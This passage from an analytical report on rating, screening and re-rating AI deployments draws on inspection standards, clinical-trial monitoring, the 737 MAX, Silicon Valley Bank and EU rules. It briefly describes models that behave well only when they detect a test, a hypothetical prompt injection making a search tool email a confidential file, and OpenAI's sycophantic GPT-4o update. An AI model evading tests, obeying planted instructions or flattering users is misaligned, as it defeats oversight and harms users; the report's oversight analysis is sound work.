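The calculation depends on a hit rate that the organisation does not know at the start. The organisation could measure it directly by fully evaluating some of the deployments that the screen has cleared, but finding no under-rated ones in a small sample would prove very little. After 200 screens, only about 1.2 of the roughly 187 cleared deployments would be under-rated, so ten random full evaluations among them would have about a 6% chance of finding one.

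The 20 high-rated deployments are a better test set. The organisation evaluates all of them anyway, so it can run the screen on each one first and count how many the screen flags. If it flags 14, the estimated hit rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. Even the lower end is well above what the rule requires at a false-alarm rate of 5%. But these deployments may be easier to recognise than hidden ones, because staff have already recognised them.

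Decoys could address this. Staff could copy a harmless summariser into a test environment, secretly give the copy access to payroll data and leave its description unchanged. If the people running the screen do not know which deployments are decoys, the share of decoys they flag is a fairer estimate of the share of concealed dangers they would catch. The estimate applies only to the kinds of danger that someone thought to imitate.

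### What a full evaluation misses

The screening rule assumed that a full evaluation always finds the danger. ADAMON provides a rough check on such assumptions, because monitors and auditors both examined how 1,402 patients had given their consent. One or both reported a problem in 508 cases, and the monitors reported 432 of these, or 85%. The auditors may have missed some problems too, so the true share could be lower. Extensive monitoring made little difference. Among cases in which monitors reported no problem, auditors found one in 7.0% with extensive monitoring and 8.7% with lighter monitoring. An evaluator has many more ways to miss a problem in an AI agent with a dozen tools than in a consent form, which is a short document with a signature and a date.

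Testing randomly selected deployments removes the bias that comes from choosing which ones to test, but it doesn't correct for dangers that the test cannot detect. If 2% of deployments are under-rated and full evaluations catch 80% of dangers, random checks will on average put the under-rated share at 1.6%.

Screening still finds more under-rated deployments than random full evaluations do. With 32.6 units of effort, random full evaluations would now find 0.52. Screening would find about 2.2 if the screen and the follow-up missed dangers independently, and up to 2.8 if the follow-up confirmed everything the screen had correctly flagged. Imperfect evaluations therefore weaken the estimate of how often ratings fail much more than they weaken the case for screening.

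An organisation could correct its estimate if the misses were spread evenly. The IRS adjusts statistically for misreporting that its auditors have difficulty finding, but its misses are uneven. In a 2021 study of tax evasion among the richest Americans, the IRS researcher John Guyton and colleagues found that random audits missed most evasion through offshore accounts and through businesses whose profits are taxed on their owners' returns. Both matter most at the top of the income distribution, so the audits underestimated evasion most where the sums were largest. Henderson and colleagues cite this work as a possible reason for the large errors in their own predictions for high earners.

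Guyton and colleagues found the gap by comparing the random audits with evidence from other enforcement work. More random audits of the same kind would have made the underestimate more precise without correcting it. In the low tier, standard tests could similarly miss a deployment that behaves well whenever it detects a test, or one that fails only after weeks of ordinary use. To find such deployments, the organisation would have to vary its methods as well as its targets. For instance, it could give a few of the randomly chosen deployments to a second team that reads their activity logs instead of running the standard tests.

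## What should trigger a closer look?

Random checks reach any one deployment too rarely to catch every change. Even with 80 random screens a year, the organisation in the example would check each of its 400 low-rated deployments about once every five years. Triggers are meant to catch changes that happen between checks.

### Four kinds of trigger

- A test result can prompt further testing, for example when a screen flags a deployment or gives an unclear answer.
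- A change to the system may be a new model, tool, permission or source of data, or the removal of a person who used to check the output.
- Signals from use include complaints, near misses (failures that somebody caught before they did harm) and growth in the number of users.
- Elapsed time needs no event. A deployment comes up for review after, say, two years, whatever has happened to it.

The meeting summariser described earlier, whose rating went out of date within a year, would have needed more than one of these. A permissions log would have shown that the administrator had let it read email. The supplier's new model would have gone unnoticed unless the supplier announced it or the organisation regularly reran the same test. When managers began using the summaries for performance reviews, nothing in the software changed, so only a complaint or a scheduled review was likely to reveal it.

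Most triggers also need a threshold. If an assistant grows from 50 users to 5,000, a trigger set at every doubling fires six times, and one set at every tenfold increase fires twice. The tenfold trigger takes a third as much work but lets the expected harm grow almost tenfold before anyone looks.

### Switching rules for inspecting goods

Buyers of manufactured goods have long used formal triggers of the test-result kind. The best known are in the standard ISO 2859-1, whose current edition is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). An inspector takes a random sample from each batch, or lot, and rejects the lot if the sample contains too many defective items. Inspection starts at a normal level. Tightened inspection usually has the same sample size but tolerates fewer defects, and reduced inspection has a much smaller sample. The inspector moves between levels according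 to fixed counts, which SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* sets out in a chart:

| Switch | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two lots rejected out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five lots in a row accepted |
| Tightened to no further sampling | Five lots rejected while on tightened inspection |
| Normal to reduced | A "switching score" of at least 30 |
| Reduced to normal | One lot rejected |

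The switching score rises by three for each lot that would have passed even at the next stricter quality limit, and resets to zero after any lot that would not. If the sampling plan allows at most one defect, each accepted lot adds two points instead. A supplier therefore needs at least 10 or 15 good lots in a row, depending on the plan, to earn reduced inspection, and loses it after one bad lot. FAO's *Information Document on Practical Examples of Sampling Plans*, a guide for food inspectors, shows a simpler version in which ten accepted lots are enough. The 2026 edition also has a level below reduced inspection, at which inspectors skip randomly chosen lots.

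The rule for tightening inspection is a compromise between false alarms and delay. Let *q* be the chance that the inspector rejects any one lot. The first rejection then takes 1 ÷ *q* lots on average. The chance that at least one more rejection follows within the next four lots is

*a* = 1 − (1 − *q*)⁴

If none follows, the count starts again. Working this through gives an average wait of

(1 + *a*) ÷ (*q* × *a*)

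lots before the switch. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, inspectors commonly design their samples to reject one in 20 lots that just meet the agreed quality and to accept one in ten that are clearly bad. The table applies the formula to those two cases and to a supplier whose quality has slipped only moderately. It also shows a stricter and a more lenient rule.

| Rule for tightening inspection | Acceptable quality (5% of lots rejected) | Moderate decline (20% rejected) | Clearly bad (90% rejected) |
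|---|---|---|---|
| One rejection | 20 lots | 5 lots | 1.1 lots |
| Two rejections in five lots | 128 lots | 13 lots | 2.2 lots |
| Two rejections in a row | 420 lots | 30 lots | 2.3 lots |

All three rules flag a clearly bad supplier almost at once. They differ in how often they flag a good supplier and how long they take to detect a moderate decline.

Even a rule that gives one false alarm every 128 lots can produce many across a fleet of AI systems. Suppose the organisation in the example checks a weekly sample of outputs from each of 100 low-rated deployments, with the same 5% chance of wrongly failing a sample. A trigger of two failures in five weeks would produce about 40 false alarms a year across the fleet, compared with 260 for a single failure and about 12 for two in a row. The organisation has capacity for 60 full evaluations a year, so it could not run one for every alarm, and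 most triggers of this sort should lead to a screen instead. Under the two-in-five rule, a deployment with a moderate decline would run for about three months before anyone took a closer look.

Manufacturers complained about false alarms too. In *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics of the MIL-STD-105D*, Brown and Rutemiller studied an American military standard with very similar rules, which critics, especially in Japan, considered too severe on acceptable goods. They calculated the share of lots the whole system would accept in the long run. In one case with samples of 32 items, it accepted 83% of lots that just met the limit and 40% of lots with three times as many defects. With samples of 200 items, the figures were 95% and 24%. Larger samples reduced both kinds of error at once, which no adjustment to the counts could do. Brown and Rutemiller also proposed a simpler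 set of rules. With the 200-item samples, these raised acceptance of lots at the limit from 94.7% to 96.8%, but also raised acceptance of lots with twice the permitted defects from 47.8% to 49.8%.

The counts also need a long series of results. The previous edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999), recommends the rules mainly for series long enough to apply them. In the original allocation for the example fleet, a low-rated deployment gets a full evaluation about once every 30 years, so five in a row would take about 150 years. The rules suit frequent, low-effort checks such as weekly samples of output, though even these would rarely detect a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers. The 2026 edition also applies the rules separately to each producer and production process. By the same logic, an organisation should restart its count when a supplier replaces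 the model, because the earlier good results came from a different model.

### TEMPER, a direct test of triggers

Calculations like these show how often a rule will trigger a closer look if the checks measure the right thing. In *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018) tested whether triggers used in actual trials identify the sites with real problems. Their study, TEMPER, ran from 2013 to 2016 in three large cancer trials, each with more than 100 sites.

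Each trial already had between 10 and 17 triggers that staff could check without visiting a site. Most were numerical, such as a site returning fewer than 80% of its forms, or leaving more than half of its data queries open for over three months. Two of the trials had a trigger for unusually few reports of serious side effects, since the site may not be reporting them. Staff could also record a "general concern" about a site.

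Every few months, the trial teams reviewed the triggers and chose sites to visit, usually those with the most triggers. For each chosen site, software proposed a match with few triggers that had about as many patients and had been in the trial about as long. The chosen sites had an average of 4.0 triggers and their matches 0.8. Monitors visited both sites, usually within four weeks of each other, and planned the same checks at each. They looked for major and critical findings, which range from errors that make some data questionable to serious threats to patients' safety. A committee reviewed these findings without knowing which sites had been triggered.

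The researchers expected about 70% of triggered sites to have a new finding that was at least major, and they made the study large enough to detect the difference if only 40% of the other sites had one. The table shows the results for the 42 pairs.

| Findings counted | Triggered sites | Untriggered sites | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new major or critical findings | 88.1% | 81.0% | 7.1 (−8.3 to 22.5) |
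| Excluding re-consent | 85.7% | 59.5% | 26.2 (8.0 to 44.4) |
| Excluding all consent findings | 69.0% | 45.2% | 23.8 (3.3 to 44.4) |
| Critical findings only | 36% | 19% | 17 (−2 to 35) |

The triggers failed on the main measure. Four out of five sites that gave no cause for concern had a serious problem that nobody had noticed from the office, and the difference between these sites and the ones that did cause concern could easily be chance.

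More than half of the major findings concerned re-consent. When a trial's safety information changes, patients may have to sign a new consent form, and many sites were slow to arrange this. The changes were typically small additions to the list of side effects, which staff could have explained without asking for a signature. Before anyone had analysed the results, the review committee recommended a separate analysis without these findings. In that analysis, the triggers clearly picked out worse sites. Only one of the 38 triggers concerned consent forms, so it's not surprising that they predicted consent problems badly. Similarly, an organisation should not expect a trigger based on user numbers to reveal a tool that leaks data.

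Even the better result does not justify visiting only triggered sites, because a trigger can be informative about individual sites and still miss most of those with serious problems. Suppose a trial has 100 sites, ten of them triggered, and the figures without re-consent apply to all of them. About nine of the triggered sites would have a serious problem, and so would about 54 of the other 90. Visiting only the triggered sites would therefore find about one in seven of the sites with serious problems. This estimate is rough because TEMPER chose matches with especially few triggers, and sites in between may have been worse.

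The monitors knew which visits were triggered, and more staff attended those visits. They also checked more consent forms there, a median of 44 compared with 35. The extra checks could have inflated the number of findings at triggered sites, but they probably do not explain the result, because the gap between the groups was larger when consent findings were excluded.

Most individual triggers were of little use. Only slow answers to data queries, departures from the trial's rules and "general concern" were even modestly associated with findings, and some of this may be due to chance because the researchers tested so many combinations. Sites that had recruited the most patients were no more likely to have problems. Growth in users could still be a useful trigger for AI, because the same fault does more harm when more people use the system.

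In *Monitoring metrics over time*, Yorke-Edwards, Diaz-Montana and colleagues (2022) followed the same triggers from one report to the next. In one trial, a single trigger stayed on throughout the study at all 16 triggered sites and at 10 of the 16 untriggered ones, so it could do little to help staff choose between them. In another, 7 of the 17 triggers never fired, and two produced most of the total score. A trigger may never fire because all is well or because its threshold is too high. Across the three trials, the number of triggers fell at 22 of 35 triggered sites after a visit. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because sites chosen at an unusually bad moment tend to look more normal at the next report.

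Cragg, Hurley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings*, examined whether the problems could have been handled without a site visit. They concluded that staff could in theory have prevented 306 of the 312 serious findings or detected them from the office, for example by keeping a log of which patients had re-consented. They call this a best case, and only 87 people, 19% of those invited, judged whether the methods were feasible. Still, the result suggests that recording a problem directly is often better than looking for an indirect indicator of it. For AI, a daily list of every tool's actual permissions would be more useful than a formula for predicting which teams have added permissions.

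### The 737 MAX and a change nobody re-rated

Recording a change is not enough if it has no effect on the rating. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a flight-control function called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down. In the original design, it operated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, depended on two kinds of sensor reading, and could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. It could then move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, and a single sensor's reading could trigger it.

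A faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX system that automatically pushes the nose down, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. A spokesman for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, said in 2019 that increasing the system's control over the aircraft had not led to a new safety assessment because the change did not affect high-speed cruise, which the agency considered the most critical phase of flight.

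Later that year the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, concluded that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard and safety assessments as the design changed. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff had known about the larger authority, but key certification engineers, who relied on the old rating, said they had not.

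For an AI deployment, the remedy would be to write down the facts each rating depends on. The entry for the summariser might read "reads calendars, cannot send messages, at most 50 users, summaries go only to people who attended". Any departure from these facts would trigger a new rating, however harmless the change looked to the person making it. Staff should always compare the tool with the facts at its last rating. If they compare each version only with the one before, a tool can go from reading calendars to moving money in a series of small steps, none of which seems to need a review.

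A single disaster can't show how often change triggers fail, and many design changes in an aircraft programme are harmless. Limiting the list of triggers to a few facts directly related to harm would keep the number of reviews manageable.

### Starting with light tests

When a trigger fires, the organisation has to decide how much testing to do. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, held workshops on how much evaluation a regulator can fairly demand from developers. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), writing in a personal capacity, present the results in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*.

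EU law requires a regulator's demands to be proportionate, meaning suitable, necessary and balanced. An evaluation is suitable if it provides at least a minimum of useful information about the risk. To do so, it should be realistic, specific to that risk, scientifically rigorous and sensitive enough to distinguish a more capable model from a less capable one. It is necessary if no evaluation with a smaller burden would be as informative. It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh the information it provides. The burden includes the cost of developing and running the evaluation, as well as intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of the model.

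Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with tests that need few resources, such as multiple-choice questions. Evaluators would move to more intensive ones if the results were inconclusive or suggested a higher risk, or if the model scored too well for the test to measure its ability. They would continue until they were confident enough in their risk estimate.

Their example is a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. A light test called HonestCyberEval shows the model the section of code where the testers have planted a flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed against real software. Success is much weaker evidence, since real attackers get no such hints, so evaluators would move on to BountyBench, which is closer to the work of security experts. CyberGym tests models on more flaws, of more kinds, and gives the most reliable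 answer, but it appears to be the most expensive of the three.

This works because the light test is easier than the real task. In many tests of deployments, though, the danger is less likely to appear than in ordinary use. Suppose a tester hides a crude instruction in a document. If the summariser ignores it, that is weak evidence of safety because a real attacker may write a subtler one, although obeying it would be strong evidence of danger. A light test can justify stopping only if the danger is more likely to appear in it than in ordinary use. A tester could, for example, take the summariser's place and write the worst output possible. If even that output could not send an email, change a record or mislead anyone about something important, heavier tests of the model would add little.

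Stepwise testing saves a lot of effort but can miss more dangerous systems. Suppose a light test takes 1 unit of effort, a medium one 5 and a heavy one 25. If 40% of systems go on to the medium test and 20% to the heavy one, the average is 1 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 8 units per system, compared with 25 if every system got the heavy test. But a dangerous system is caught only if every test flags it. If each test independently flags 90% of dangerous systems, all three flag only 73%. The earliest test should therefore be set to allow the most false alarms.

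The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has similar steps. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes the sequence as lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points, a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market, and monitoring afterwards. The trigger points can depend on factors such as elapsed time, training compute, or wider user access. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), companies will often need to use at least the most advanced methods available, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. Few multiple-choice tests will be conclusive about a very capable model, especially if it can detect that it is being tested.

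Companies may also comply with the AI Act in another way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes. More importantly for an organisation with hundreds of deployments, this part of the code covers the developers of the most advanced models, not the systems others build with them. If a bank gives its summariser access to email, the code does not require the bank to test the summariser again.

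### When developers re-test their models

Model developers have set their own triggers, mostly based on training. OpenAI's first safety framework, in December 2023, called for new evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, a measure of training effort that also accounts for better algorithms. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 used a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. If effective compute rose 64-fold, the compute triggers alone would require six evaluations at OpenAI, two at Google DeepMind and three at Anthropic.

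The companies have since revised these policies, and the differences between their numbers suggest that the numbers were matters of judgement. Apparently no one has published a test of how often a dangerous capability emerged between two evaluations. Anthropic's version had one safeguard that the 737 MAX lacked. It measured progress from the last fully assessed model, so a series of small improvements could not go unnoticed.

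OpenAI's revision of April 2025 relied less on a fixed multiple. It applied to any new or changed deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards did not address, for example because OpenAI was about to let users fine-tune the model. Unlike a compute threshold, this accounts for changes in use. But someone has to judge what is plausible, and they can be wrong in the same way as someone rating materiality. A framework hosted by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, likewise sets triggers for lighter and full evaluations during both development and deployment.

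Such triggers also depend on testers having enough time and access to respond. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release but could not properly test whether the final configuration was effective. Results from an earlier configuration may not apply to the one customers receive.

### Testing the triggers themselves

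Statisticians can calculate how often the ISO rules will raise a false alarm, and TEMPER compared real triggers with what monitors found. No comparable evidence supports the AI triggers. Mougan and colleagues say that even measuring how much information an evaluation provides is an open problem, and their cybersecurity example illustrates the method but doesn't test its accuracy.

An organisation could run its own version of TEMPER with little extra work. It already needs to screen a random sample of its low tier, so it could give the same screen to every deployment that sets off a trigger and compare how often deployments in each group are under-rated. If triggered deployments were under-rated no more often than random ones, it could drop the triggers and use the effort for more random screens.

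The comparison would take longer than TEMPER did because serious errors are much rarer. TEMPER needed only 42 pairs to distinguish 70% from 40%. If 2% of randomly chosen deployments are under-rated and 10% of triggered ones are, the organisation would need about 140 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if its checks missed nothing. At 80 random screens a year, that would take nearly two years. In the meantime, staff could plant decoys, as they would to check a screen, and see how long anyone takes to respond. This would show within days whether the trigger works at all, but not whether the deployments it picks out are more dangerous than the others.

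## How should ratings change after an incident?

After a serious incident, the organisation has to decide which ratings to change, by how much and for how long. Moving a deployment to a higher tier directs testing to where new evidence suggests danger. It also penalises the owner with more paperwork and inspections, an effect economists have studied in detail.

### The threat of closer inspection

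The US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violations it observes, and the average penalty is small compared with the cost of complying. Yet, as *Regulatory Dealing* points out, firms still comply much of the time. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed an explanation in which a regulator divides firms into two groups. It inspects the first group rarely and fines violators lightly, and it inspects the second often and fines violators heavily. A firm caught violating in the first group moves to the second, where it has a set chance of moving back if it is found complying.

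Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model with these figures:

| | Lightly inspected group | Heavily inspected group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Result of an inspection | Violators move to the other group | Compliant firms have a 90% chance of moving back |

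Suppose compliance costs a firm 200 per period. In the heavily inspected group, violating costs an average of 0.5 × 300, or 150, so a firm that looked only one period ahead would violate. But it would then never leave the group, and paying an average of 150 forever amounts to 1,500 if the firm discounts future costs by 10% per period.

The firm can do better by complying in the heavily inspected group and violating in the other. Let *L* be its total expected cost starting in the lightly inspected group and *H* its total expected cost starting in the heavily inspected one. Then

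*L* = 0.2 × 50 + 0.9 × (0.8*L* + 0.2*H*)

*H* = 200 + 0.9 × (0.55*H* + 0.45*L*)

The 0.45 is the chance that the regulator inspects a compliant firm and moves it back (0.5 × 0.9). Solving the equations gives about 599 for *L* and 877 for *H*. Since 877 is far below 1,500, the firm complies. It pays 200 to avoid an average fine of 150 because compliance also gives it a chance to move back, an effect economists call leverage.

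In this model, firms with very low compliance costs always comply, and those with very high costs never do. A firm with a compliance cost of 200 violates about 69% of the time, while it is in the lightly inspected group, and complies the other 31%. If the regulator spread the same number of inspections evenly and fined every violator it caught 300, the average fine for violating would be about 88, and this firm would never comply. Cason and Gangadharan chose their figures to make the incentives clear, so a regulator could probably find a more efficient combination.

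The result is only partly encouraging for an organisation with many AI systems. The threat of a higher tier works best on owners who are already in one, and an owner in the low tier may still hide a risky permission until somebody finds it.

In the experiment, 114 students made these choices for small payments. With a compliance cost of 200, students in the heavily inspected group violated 37% of the time when the chance of moving back was 90%, and 49% of the time when it was 10%. The better chance of leaving did reduce violations, but by much less than the model's predicted drop from 100% to 0%.

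Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, showed that a regulator could manage with fewer inspections by moving firms into the target group at random and releasing them only after an inspection finds them compliant. Another explanation, proposed in *Regulatory Dealing*, is that the EPA tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere.

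### Escalating fines for air pollution

The EPA labels some plants that break air-pollution rules "high priority violators", which exposes them to more inspections and higher fines. An early draft of a study of this system, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), describes a Texas refinery that received the label in 2011 after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak. The label doubled the refinery's fine for a smaller release in 2012. The refinery made two investments in reducing pollution, including better monitoring, and returned to ordinary scrutiny in 2013.

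*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) uses more than two million quarterly records of industrial plants from 2007 to 2013. From the plants' decisions to invest in cleaner equipment, it estimates how much the plants wanted to avoid fines, inspections and the label itself. It then simulates what they would do if repeat offenders faced the same fines as other violators. The published version estimates that pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same. To keep damage at its current level, the EPA would have to raise fines by 519%.

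These effects are large, but they come from a model, not from an experiment in which the EPA stopped escalating fines. According to the draft, escalating fines more steeply would have little further effect. Few organisations fine their own teams, but extra scrutiny can also be a penalty. In the draft's simpler model, the average plant disliked the high-priority label about as much as a fine of $10,900 a quarter.

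The estimates depend on owners knowing what they are doing and responding to penalties, so they apply less to honest misjudgement. If a supplier's update makes a summariser vulnerable to hidden instructions without the owner knowing, the threat of a higher tier will not make the owner act. Moving such a deployment to a higher tier helps only because evaluators then test it properly, so the benefit depends on how soon they start.

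### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served mostly technology companies and their investors, grew from about $50 billion in assets at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The Federal Reserve puts banks with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets in a regional group with lighter supervision, and gives larger banks a dedicated team and stricter rules. In 2018 it raised the boundary from $50 billion to $100 billion. The Federal Reserve's own 2023 review found that this change delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years.

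| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | The bank moved into the large-bank group |
| July 2021 | The regional team issued its last ratings, all satisfactory |
| November 2021 | The new team found the bank's liquidity planning below expectations and was considering a downgrade |
| August 2022 | Supervisors issued the first downgrade |
| March 2023 | The bank failed while an agreement requiring improvements was still in draft |

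Supervisors had no plan for moving the bank between groups, so they started to build the new team only after the move. They had also held back as the bank approached $100 billion, partly because senior officials worried that supervisors would impose the stricter rules early. Between 2017 and 2019, supervisors spent fewer hours on the bank while its assets rose.

The old rating also delayed the new one. In late 2021 the new team considered rating the bank's governance deficient. But the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months before, so the new team and other officials decided they did not yet have enough support for a downgrade and waited for another examination. The bank's liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals, had the best possible rating until August 2022. On 9 March 2023, customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next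 day. The deposit insurance fund lost an estimated $16.1 billion.

Faster downgrades might not have saved the bank, whose managers already had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. Its problems began before its fastest growth. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* concludes that the bank's controls were unsuitable even for a $50 billion firm. The satisfactory ratings were therefore probably wrong from the start as well as out of date.

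An organisation could avoid some of these delays for its AI systems. If an assistant's low rating assumes at most 50 users, evaluators could screen the assistant when it reaches 40. Raising a rating should not require stronger evidence than the owner needed to get the low one.

### What should move after an AI incident?

Suppose hidden instructions on a web page cause a policy search tool in the example fleet's low tier to email a confidential personnel file to a stranger. The organisation should reconsider more than that tool's rating.

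- **The deployment.** The search tool should move to the high tier the same day, and an administrator should remove its email permission while evaluators investigate.
- **Deployments that share the faulty part.** If 300 low-rated deployments use the same model, all of them may follow hidden instructions. Perhaps only 12 of them can also send messages or change records. Evaluators can try the same attack on those 12 first.
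- **The rule that rated it low.** If the rating form treated every "internal search tool" as low without asking what the tool could do, staff need to re-rate every deployment that got its rating this way, including those on other models.

A payroll assistant built on a different model might resist the attack and still have a wrong rating because of the same form. A search limited to the faulty model would miss the wrong rating.

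Moving one deployment to a different rating is easy to reverse, so the organisation can do it before it fully understands the cause of the incident. It should be slower to change a rule that affects hundreds of deployments, because a mistaken diagnosis could produce a worse rule. The causes of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, for example, are still in dispute more than three years later. In its 2023 review, the Federal Reserve partly blamed policy changes that made supervisors slower to act. In a new review, outside consultants instead blame unclear authority and accountability among supervisors, according to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026). The consultants assessed the conclusions of three earlier government reviews, and their findings are preliminary, as Campbell (2026) explains in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new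 insights for later*.

Lawmakers questioned the consultants' independence in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), because the firm appeared to have close ties to the official who designed the 2019 deregulation of large banks. Michelle Bowman, who leads supervision at the Federal Reserve and hired the firm, had voted for that deregulation. An organisation could avoid a similar dispute by having someone who did not write its rating form investigate whether the form was at fault.

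### How much should one incident change the estimate?

One incident in the low tier is evidence that other low ratings are wrong too, and we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how strong that evidence is. Suppose the risk staff think 1, 8 or 25 of the 400 deployments are under-rated, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Assume that each under-rated deployment independently has a 5% chance of a serious incident in a year and that correctly rated ones have no chance of one.

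With *k* under-rated deployments, the chance of exactly one incident in a year is

*k* × 0.05 × 0.95^(*k* − 1)

The staff multiply this by the chance they originally gave to *k*, then divide each of the three products by their sum, 15.0%.

| Under-rated deployments | Chance before the incident | Chance of exactly one incident | Product | Chance after the incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% | 3.0% | 20% |
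| 8 | 30% | 28% | 8.4% | 56% |
| 25 | 10% | 36% | 3.6% | 24% |

Before the incident, the expected number of under-rated deployments was 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 25, or 5.5. Afterwards it is about 10.7, so the estimated share of wrong ratings in the tier has roughly doubled, from 1.4% to 2.7%. This increase justifies checking more of the tier, but not moving all 400 deployments to a higher one.

The answer depends on the assumptions. If each under-rated deployment had only a 1% chance of an incident in a year, the expected number of under-rated deployments after one incident would be about 14, because a single failure would then be evidence of a larger number. If the staff had been much more confident in their ratings, starting with chances of 90%, 9% and 1%, the expected number would rise from 1.9 to about 4.6.

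Further testing can also lower the estimate. Suppose the organisation runs its 80 random screens on the other 399 deployments and finds none under-rated. If a deployment is under-rated, a screen has a 70% chance of detecting it. With 24 other under-rated deployments, the screens would all come back clear only about 2% of the time. The chance that the tier contained 25 under-rated deployments therefore falls from 24% to between 1% and 2%, and the expected number falls to about 4.7, including the tool that failed. The same calculation would not be valid for the 12 deployments chosen because they resembled the failed tool, since those are not a random sample.

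### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces the problem to several training changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

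OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour and of skills such as maths and coding had generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users, with further checks on topics such as suicide. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. But some of the expert testers who talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company had to weigh the experts' impressions against the favourable figures, and it released the update. By Sunday 27 April it saw that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

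OpenAI had misjudged the materiality of both the update and one of ChatGPT's uses. It had expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance. Many people had also started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, but OpenAI had not made that use a primary focus of its safety work.

After the incident, OpenAI withdrew the faulty model and changed its rules for future ones. It said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence came from indirect measurements or testers' impressions and user trials looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to explain the known limitations of smaller updates.

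Later evidence suggests that OpenAI kept at least part of this promise. Its August 2025 safety report for GPT-5 included a sycophancy test, with lower scores being better, on which the main model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. But this result doesn't show whether OpenAI would hold back a model that failed. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, many users complained, and the sudden change upset people who relied on the older model. Within days, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying customers. Restoring a familiar model is different from launching a new one, but users' preferences again outweighed a worse result on sycophancy.

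Restoring the earlier version in April did not fully solve the problem either. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* cites accounts of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced before the update, and argues that the update made an existing pattern much worse.

### Incident duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way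 that could obscure the cause.

Because the duty applies to high-risk systems, it will have little practical effect until the delayed classification rules start to apply in December 2027. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

The reporting duty is weakest for the systems whose ratings are most likely to be too low, because a provider that has judged its own system not to be high-risk will normally assume it has nothing to report. If that judgement was wrong, the authority may have to learn of the incident from a victim, a journalist or a customer. It can then re-evaluate the system and reclassify it.

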